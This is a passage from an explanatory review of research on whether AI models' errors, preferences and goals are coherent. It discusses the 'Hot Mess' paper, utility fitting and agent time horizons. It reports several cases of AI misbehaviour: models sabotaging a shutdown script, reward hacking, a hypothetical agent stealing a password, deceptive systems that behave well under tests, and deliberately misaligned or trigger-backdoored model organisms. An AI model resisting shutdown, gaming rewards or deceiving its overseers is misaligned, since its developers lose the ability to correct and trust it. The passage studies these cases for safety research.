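In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a small model's bias in this test reflects a lack of ability, not a tendency to pursue something else. A co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper replied that they found the distinction unclear and that the question is what kind of failure remains as models improve. Another commenter considered the result real evidence that models learn the right target first, but left open how strong that evidence is.

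This seems to me fairly weak evidence about wrong goals, and RobertM's objection suggests why. The training data showed a program pursuing one objective, so the models had no other objective to learn. In the chest-opening example, by contrast, an agent could earn its reward whether it wanted open chests or keys. A test of whether models learn the right goal before they become competent would need to include a wrong goal that fitted the training equally well.

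RobertM also accuses the paper of selective emphasis. The abstract reports that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but by his reading coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size in four of the five groups of questions, and he thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. He first claimed that coherence increased in "almost every" experiment, but corrected this after a commenter objected.

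The author who replied to him argued that the balance of evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments. Two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the effect of size, Sohl-Dickstein's survey of opinions and the artificial valley, show a clear increase in incoherence. The third is the only one that measured real language models, so its mixed results deserve the most weight. The author's more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, is easier to defend.

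### Measuring the same answers again

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem with the results on model size. The problem arises when models answer with a single letter, as the downloadable models did in those experiments.

The replacement of zeros with one in a trillion makes the central answer $\bar f$ almost certain of whichever option the model chose most often. If a model answers A six times, B three times and C once, $\bar f$ gives A about 4,000 times the probability of B. Let $p_c$ be the fraction of runs with the correct answer and $p_m$ the fraction with the model's commonest answer. Then

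$$\text{error} \approx (1-p_c)L, \qquad \text{bias}^2 \approx (p_m-p_c)L, \qquad \text{variance} \approx (1-p_m)L,$$

where $L$ is about 27.6, the penalty for giving the correct option a probability of one in a trillion. If the commonest answer is correct, then $p_m = p_c$, the bias disappears and all the error counts as variance.

Graham and colleagues ran Hägele and colleagues' own code on some invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options, of which A is correct:

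| Answers in nine runs | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| 8 A, 1 B | 1.000 |
| 4 A, 3 B, 2 C | 0.997 |
| 3 A, 3 B, 3 C | 0.940 |
| 1 A, 8 B | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets the highest possible incoherence score, above a model that splits its answers equally among the three options.

The score for a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers two questions 100 times each. It always gets the first wrong in the same way, and it gets the second wrong 10 times. Its score is 10/110, or 0.09. A larger model always gets the first question right and gets the second wrong only 5 times. It changes its answer half as often as the small model, but its score is 5/5, or 1. Graham and colleagues conclude that this effect alone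 could produce the reported trend with model size.

They then applied four other measures to the original answers:

- Answer entropy is a measure of how widely the answers to a question are spread.
- Self-disagreement is how often two answers to the same question differ.
- Flip rate is how often an answer differs from the model's commonest one.
- Lapse rate is how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

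On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on the hardest fifth of GPQA and on the full set.

This is convincing evidence that the larger models in these families behave more uniformly across runs. It largely removes the support the multiple-choice tests seemed to give the hot mess hypothesis. The results on reasoning length are less affected, because the commercial models gave probabilities instead of single letters and Graham and colleagues didn't reanalyse those results.

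The new measures also have a limitation. Each question has only one right answer, so a model that learns more will give the same answer more often even if its aims haven't changed. In the worked example, moving from six correct answers to nine reduces self-disagreement from 0.54 to 0.18. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know what the remaining errors look like, which we can't learn from how often a model changes its answer. A more direct test would take only the wrong answers and check how often they match.

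### Consistent errors and wrong goals

Even a perfect measurement of bias wouldn't show that a model has a wrong goal. A model may always give the same wrong date for a battle because a popular book contains a misprint. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case a model that always gives the right answer counts as consistently mistaken. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that the answer keys contain no errors.

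They divide bias further according to its source:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first term is how far the model's average behaviour is from the objective its developers trained it on, and the second is how far that objective is from what they intended. ("Mesa" comes from "mesa-optimiser", an optimiser that arises inside a trained system and may have its own objective.) Suppose developers want a customer service agent to solve people's problems, but they reward it for closing complaints. If the agent leaves complaints open because it can't work the software, that contributes to the first term. If it closes them without helping anyone, it is doing what it was rewarded for, and the gap between that reward and the developers' intention contributes to the second term.

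As models improve, the variance and the first term should both shrink, but the second term won't, because getting better at pursuing the wrong objective doesn't correct the objective. For example, suppose the first term starts at 0.5, the second is 0.3 and the variance is 0.36. Error-incoherence is then $0.36/(0.8^2+0.36)$, or 0.36. If improvement reduces the first term to 0.05 and the variance to 0.0036 but leaves the second term at 0.3, error-incoherence falls to 0.03, and nearly all the remaining error comes from competently pursuing a badly chosen objective.

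Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a badly specified objective to any meaningful degree. Their results therefore don't cover reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. They say they worry about reward hacking, and that their findings make research on it relatively more important.

RobertM mainly objects that error-incoherence has little to do with danger. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and asks why its huge "incoherence" should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals contrary to his interests. The author replied that this would be a much better position, because when the model did pursue a wrong goal, it would be unlikely to pursue the same one in other copies or at other times. This answer is sensible if the model's errors differ from one another, but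 a high incoherence score doesn't guarantee that they do, as the agent that steals the same password in one run out of 100 shows.

RobertM and the author also disagree about AI systems that deceive their developers. RobertM says that the paper practically rules them out by assumption. The author answers that such a system would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true if researchers can observe the outcome, but a deceptive system that behaved perfectly during the tests would make no errors for the method to split.

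Another commenter in the same thread gives a better reason for thinking the split matters. Many pessimists expect AI systems to develop very general abilities before training has given them the right goals. A system like that should fail consistently, because it could pursue its goals effectively and would have little reason to act at random. If it picked a new goal every day, it would keep abandoning its projects and achieve little. Mostly inconsistent failures would therefore be some evidence against the pessimists' view. The commenter still thinks a fair summary would call the paper's evidence "extremely weak".

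The author who defended the paper trusts this kind of evidence more than thought experiments about superintelligence, because simple trends measured in small models have often continued in much larger ones. That preference is generally reasonable, but a trend in a ratio is useful only if we know what the ratio measures. The reanalysis by Graham and colleagues suggests that this ratio mostly tracked accuracy.

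In response to the criticism, one author agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and another apologised for a hastily written accompanying blog post. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes the original post's claim that "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues claim only that scale doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" in most places, though its abstract still describes larger models in several settings as "more incoherent".

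### Counting contradictions

In their main experiment, Graham and colleagues looked for cases in which a model's answers to the same question contradict one another so badly that nobody could sincerely believe them all. This approach does not split errors into bias and variance.

A perfectly coherent model can give different answers to a question if the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference among the possible answers. Graham and colleagues mention an earlier test in which models sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down mid-task. The sabotage, which looked like a drive for self-preservation, mostly disappeared when other researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

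They therefore wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clear answer. The questions included whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back to its owner, whether someone can drive after four beers, and whether the model has goals that its developers didn't intend. The models could answer in their own words, and a model that always refused to answer counted as consistent.

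Each model answered every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then acted as a judge and sorted the answers into groups that were compatible with one another. If $p_k$ is the fraction of answers in group $k$, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. If all 20 answers are compatible, $e^H$ is 1. An equal division between two positions gives 2, and a single dissenting answer gives about 1.2.

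Answers from the 16 ordinary chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 percent of questions, depending on the model. A second judge model agreed with the first in 92 percent of cases about whether a set of answers contained a contradiction.

Graham and colleagues do not claim that this proves the chat models coherent. They designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and many of the questions concern subjects on which developers train their models to give a standard answer. Twenty answers are also too few to reveal rare behaviour. The chat models had their separate reasoning stage switched off or set to low. Hägele and colleagues found the most variation after long reasoning, so the test may have missed the conditions in which these models are least consistent.

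The researchers compared the chat models with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 given extra training on narrow sets of examples. Safety researchers use these as "model organisms", deliberately created cases of misalignment that they study much as biologists study mice. One version had learned to write insecure code, and in earlier research this training had made a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Another had learned to cheat on tasks by exploiting how they were scored. A third, called Wolf, had learned harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography.

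These models contradicted themselves far more often. The model trained on insecure code had an average spread of 0.89, or about 2.4 effective positions per question. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible accounts. When asked about unintended goals, it sometimes boasted of wanting power and sometimes claimed that it broke rules to make the world better. Wolf often said it was Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they themselves were. It seems to have learned to mention Hitler more than to adopt his identity.

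Some of the models may contradict themselves because the narrow training damaged their general ability. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 94 percent to 78 percent for the model trained on insecure code and to 74 percent for the one trained to cheat. But Wolf lost no accuracy and still contradicted itself, so this damage can't fully explain the contradictions.

A high rate of harmful answers doesn't show that a model has a stable harmful goal. If half of a model's answers are malicious and half are kind, it may have no stable goal. Researchers who study such models to learn how a consistently misaligned AI would behave may be studying something quite different.

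Graham and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent. Adding written reasoning to the training examples helped, but the models remained much less consistent than the ordinary chat models. For models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal number of harmless examples restored the original level of consistency. Mixing didn't fix the problem in Wolf, since a version trained mostly on ordinary answers, with the Hitler material appearing only after a special trigger, still confused its own identity with the user's whenever the trigger was present.

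## Whether models' preferences grow more consistent with scale

Testing whether a language model's preferences are consistent in the economists' sense requires comparing its answers to different questions. Asking the same question twenty times shows only whether the answers to that question contradict one another, and a model with circular preferences could still give the same answer every time.

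Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that circular preferences become rarer as models become more capable, and that a utility function describes large models' choices well. They concluded that value systems have emerged in AI. Later researchers confirmed that models choose consistently from a fixed list of outcomes, but found much less consistency when they changed the outcomes or the setting.

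### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any tendency to favour one letter. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs whose utilities looked close and on outcomes they had compared less often.

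They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, a method that goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, one divides the difference between their means by their combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

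The model picks $x$ with probability $\Phi(d)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. Suppose both variances are 0.5. If the means are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If the mean of $x$ is higher by 1, the model picks $x$ 84 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 98 percent of the time.

The researchers find the means and variances that best match the answers, then check the result against choices they left out of the fitting. A Thurstonian model treats occasional contradictions as random variation, so a good fit shows that one ranking explains most of the choices, though some may still go against it.

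### What changed as models improved

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by a model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Hägele and colleagues also used. More capable models chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities predicted the left-out choices more accurately. They also had fewer circular preferences. For the largest models, these appeared in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples, compared with the 25 percent expected if every choice were a coin toss.

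Larger models also came closer to the expected utility rule. The researchers offered gambles, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, and compared the fitted utility of each gamble with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as capability rose, including when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves. For example, a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should have a utility equal to the average for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. When models judged the probabilities, the correlation between a model's MMLU score and its error was about −0.68.

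The researchers also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. That is much better than guessing, but the utilities still don't explain many of the choices.

Some of the improvement with scale may have little to do with values. The models on the researchers' list ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and a very small model may not understand the options it is given. Its choices would then be circular whatever it preferred. If so, the trend could level off once models understand the options well enough, and there are signs that it has. Zhou and Ackerman, who used the same method in 2026, found that fitted utilities predicted 93.6 percent of the choices left out of the fitting for Qwen3.5 9B and 93.4 percent for the far larger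 DeepSeek V3.2.

The evidence that large models have complete preferences is also weaker than the evidence that their preferences don't run in circles. When GPT-4o had to choose between \$3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was listed first. It consistently took the money when the amount was \$10,000 and the car when the amount was \$1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as indifference, and they found that utilities fitted better when they averaged the two orders. But a truly indifferent agent should prefer the money if it were raised by one dollar, while an agent with a preferential gap, like Thornley's owner of the Fabergé egg, would still prefer neither option. The amounts tested are too far apart to tell which describes GPT-4o, and a choice limited to A or B has no answer for a model that ranks neither option above the other.

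### Seven versions of the same outcome

Philosophers often point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested whether models' preferences carry over to new versions of the same outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took 146 statements from the earlier list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a "ladder" with the original in the middle. One ladder might run from a patient surviving in constant pain to the same patient recovering completely. People revised 35 ladders. GPT-5.5 then checked that the versions were in the right order and that each step changed the intended property, and 100 ladders passed.

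The researchers compared all seven versions on each ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times, half of them in reverse order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one fixed statement as the outcome improved. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if it never falls. Here are two invented curves, with the number of times out of 20 that a model chooses each version:

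| Version | 1 (worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second curve fails because the model chooses the fifth version less often than the fourth, although the fifth is better.

The clearest comparison is between three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with its reasoning stage switched off and on:

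| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the middle model did better than the largest both with and without it. The smallest model with reasoning also beat the largest without it. Across all 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of curves passed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60 percent, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

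Both patterns had exceptions. Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models tested, had the highest score, at 80.1 percent with reasoning on. GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent when reasoning was turned on.

Ajayi and colleagues also asked the models to choose directly between two versions of the same outcome, and they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 did so at least 99 percent of the time. The models therefore mostly agreed with the order of the ladders but didn't always follow it when comparing the same outcomes with something else, which is the most convincing evidence that their preferences are inconsistent.

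### What a failed curve means

Strict monotonicity is a harsh standard, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. Each curve has six steps, and a single step in the wrong direction fails the whole curve. If every step had an independent 92 percent chance of going the right way, only about 61 percent of curves would pass, close to the average the researchers found.

A failed curve doesn't necessarily involve a circular preference either. If a model chooses one version 18 times out of 20 and a better version 17 times, the curve fails, but the model still prefers both versions to the fixed statement. A fall from 18 to 4 would be a real reversal, but it also counts as one failure. The researchers therefore also used looser measures. For 95 percent of model-ladder combinations, an outcome's position on its ladder helped predict choices the researchers had left out of the fitting, so the models were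 clearly responding to how good the outcomes were.

In another way the test is generous, because a flat curve passes. A model that always prefers curing a disease to receiving a kayak will get seven zeros in a row, however much the kayak improves. That preference is reasonable, but a decisive model can pass many such curves without noticing small differences. The curves for Opus 4.6 were unusually flat. Reasoning may also have helped GPT-5.4 partly by making its choices more lopsided. When the researchers switched reasoning on, the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend fell at all three sizes, from 77 to 66 percent for the largest model.

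The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Many choices are easy on a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes, and a Thurstonian model can treat mistakes about similar outcomes as noise, but a ladder consists entirely of similar outcomes. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026), GPT-5.1 did well on a fixed list of 144 teaching scenarios, some of which followed an educational principle while others ignored or contradicted it. Only 0.22 percent of sampled triples formed circles, and a Thurstonian model matched 92.8 percent of the choices. GPT-5.4 could probably do as well on such a list and still fail many ladders.

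Three models from one family are too small a sample to show that size never improves consistency, and the models may differ in training as well as size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model's values more coherent, but they didn't test this.

### The same choice in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on superficial details. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave very similar rankings in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long unrelated software code. But none of these changes gave the models a different task.

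In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and compared these with the choices the models made without a writing task. The models still ranked the 50 outcomes in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. *Utility Engineering* had found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as highly as roughly ten American lives. If that rate changed by the same factor, the number of American lives could fall to about four or rise to about 25.

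In a separate test, the models compared 15 countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was also the most sensitive to the setting. Its rankings differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, against 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. This may be a sign of skill, since a more capable model may be better at fitting its answer to a Reddit post, just as a speechwriter chooses different arguments for different politicians. But its answer to the question asked on its own may also be a response to one particular setting. Trhlik and colleagues found that these answers weren't even an average of the answers in the other settings.

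Preferences can also change with the length of an answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred how models rank 301 values, such as honesty and privacy, from their decisions in everyday dilemmas. They then asked for longer answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those the model valued most. The rankings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Rankings from 5 arguments also matched those from 10 or 20 poorly, although the rankings from 10 and 20 agreed better with each other. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so we can't infer anything about scale. The order of arguments is also an imperfect measure of what a model values, because a writer may open with the most persuasive argument instead of the one behind the decision.

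### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate Chinese text. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

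Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could do better work when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well. Their work then won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models did respond to what the sponsor would fund. When winning would pay for something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of the time against work written with no sponsor.

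This is fairly good evidence that the models weren't pursuing their stated preferences as goals. A single-minded stamp collector would write a better essay if he believed it would earn him stamps. The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, but the results with harmful causes make this explanation less likely. Their stated preferences could still be real in a weaker sense, just as a surgeon may prefer one charity to another without operating more carefully when the fee goes to her favourite.

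Models' preferences seem to affect their behaviour more when a task directly concerns the outcomes they have preferences about. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals to help, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did other tasks.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another mismatch, in games with other players. Agents' choices in tasks designed to reveal their preferences suggest concern for other players and the environment, but in the games they favour their own payoff more than those preferences predict. The concern may still be real, because an agent that would like to share may keep everything if it expects the others to cheat. As Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies, we can't infer what an agent wants from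 its moves without assumptions about how it chooses them. The paper therefore estimates agents' priorities and their decision-making habits together, which predicts their behaviour better.

Models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide too. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they do. Other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own did (0.24), and larger models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones. These self-descriptions seem to reflect roughly how AI systems behave in general, but little about how one model differs from another.

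The apparent gap between a model's stated principles and its choices also depends on how researchers ask, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) excluded Claude from its comparison because Claude mostly stayed neutral on general questions and so had no consistent stated principles to compare with its choices. If researchers had allowed Claude to answer only A or B, they might have credited it with a preference.

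### Consistent values without a single goal

Large models seem to have broadly consistent preferences over a fixed list of outcomes, which suggests that their answers are not arbitrary. But the evidence that consistency keeps improving with size is weak for recent models. Consistency also would not make a model single-minded, because one utility function can combine many values. For example, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o gave weight to human lives in many countries, money and the model's own wellbeing.

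More capable models had stronger preferences against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that wanted power would have a reason to hide it.

One of their findings does resemble Bostrom's prediction that an agent will protect its goals. Larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strongest ones. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values. An agent may dislike the prospect of new values without being able to keep its old ones. In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

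Their results on money suggest that some preferences may not even be stable over time. They asked models to choose between \$1,000 now and other sums after delays of one month to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and this kind of curve fitted better as models became more capable. Economists know that people who discount the future this way tend to change their minds. Suppose an agent divides each reward by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It compares \$1,000 in 12 months with \$1,500 in 13 months:

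| When it chooses | Value of \$1,000 | Value of \$1,500 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 77 | 107 | Wait for \$1,500 |
| After 12 months | 1,000 | 750 | Take \$1,000 |

An agent with a hyperbolic discount curve can have consistent preferences on each date and still abandon its plan to wait for a larger payment when a smaller, earlier one comes due. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise instead that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. Both can be true of the same agent, but GPT-4o never had to wait for a payment, so we don't know whether it would have kept to its first choice.

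## Whether agents hold one goal through long tasks

A model can answer a question about future payments in seconds and never have to keep to its choice. An agent that works for hours does have to keep to something, which raises two separate questions: whether it can stay on a task somebody gave it, and whether it brings a goal of its own to every task. An agent can do the first without the second, just as a taxi driver can take every passenger to the destination that passenger chose. Nearly all the measurements concern the first question.

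### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR gets its figures. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks, and times them. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. In simplified form, the curve is

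$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the agent's 50 percent time horizon and $b$ sets how steeply its chances fall. If $h$ is two hours and $b$ is 1, the agent has an even chance on a two-hour task, an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour task.

METR's estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
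|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first two figures come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The horizon used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

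METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). An agent that succeeds at most of those could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and METR couldn't tell which from these tasks. In June, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust.

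*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a later figure for a different ability, solving problems without writing out any reasoning. It puts the horizon of OpenAI's newest flagship model at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the model came close to exhausting that set of tasks too. This figure isn't comparable with METR's and is little evidence of how well a model stays on a long job.

METR's horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents often finish them several times faster, partly because they take fewer actions and can write a program in one go. An agent that works this way has little chance to lose track of its goal, so a longer horizon may reflect greater skill as well as greater persistence. But METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the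 earlier ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. An agent can't complete many tasks like the debugging example without keeping to its goal.

The 50 percent figure covers tasks on which an agent's success rate varies widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails the same task every time is probably missing a skill the task requires, not losing track of its goal.

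### Reliability on longer tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten downloadable models 396 tasks, some that would take a person less than five minutes and others more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times, in two software setups. In the standard setup, the average success rate fell from 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 percent on the longest.

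The fall in scores depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished jobs, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing scores barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person most of an hour may need only four to eight actions from an agent, whereas a programming task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. Human working time is therefore only a rough guide to how long an agent has to keep working toward its goal.

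Khanal and colleagues also report that the strongest models vary more on long tasks than on short ones, and they regard this as a sign of capability. They divide the variance in success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. But when a result is either success or failure, its variance depends on the success rate $p$ and equals $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. We can therefore predict most of the reported ratio from success rates alone:

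| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Ratio predicted from success rates | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

DeepSeek V3 has a high ratio because it almost always succeeds at short tasks and sometimes fails at long ones. Llama has a low ratio because it nearly always fails at long ones. The formula also calculates variance across different tasks, although the text describes it as variation between runs. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length, but they compared repeated attempts at the same task, so the ratio doesn't support their finding.

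Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making sense and starts going round in circles or contradicting itself. They found the highest rates, up to 19 percent, among the strongest models, and suggest that these models attempt more ambitious plans. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses over five steps. It would miss an agent that keeps calling the same tool, and could flag one that sensibly uses five different tools to search, read, write, run and check. The rates may therefore partly measure how many different things the stronger models do.

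The second setup gave each agent a notepad whose contents reappeared at every step. If agents failed mainly because they forgot what they were doing, notes should have helped, but they didn't improve any model's scores on long tasks and lowered some. Writing notes uses up steps, so this result doesn't rule out forgetting. But it is some evidence against the proposal, made in response to the "Hot Mess" paper, that losing track of information causes most inconsistency.

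### Separating effort from ability

An agent can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, devised a way to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

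$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from choosing at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are weak.

The hard part is finding $R_{\text{full}}$. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading was slightly wrong, so it needed several to get a good estimate. The researchers first asked the model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. This builder's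 average tower height is $R_{\text{full}}$. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm. The model beats random towers by 1.2 cm and the simulated builder beats them by 1.8 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions it also had to build the towers it planned, while the software changed a fifth of its actions at random and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

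Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed of the eight models tested in spring 2025. Both seemed to fall slightly short when gathering information, though the gap was small enough to be uncertain. Gemini 1.5 Pro came next. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness was lower. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

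Long conversations don't fully explain why models fall short of their full ability when they manage a whole task themselves. The Gemini models generally did better when they were led through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it up to its full ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, including one in which a tower collapsed and they could choose whether to rebuild it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness may be a fairly general property of a model, like conscientiousness in people.

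Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in their instructions. They note that developers may also have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score could therefore mean that a model was also pursuing another objective.

### Drifting towards another goal

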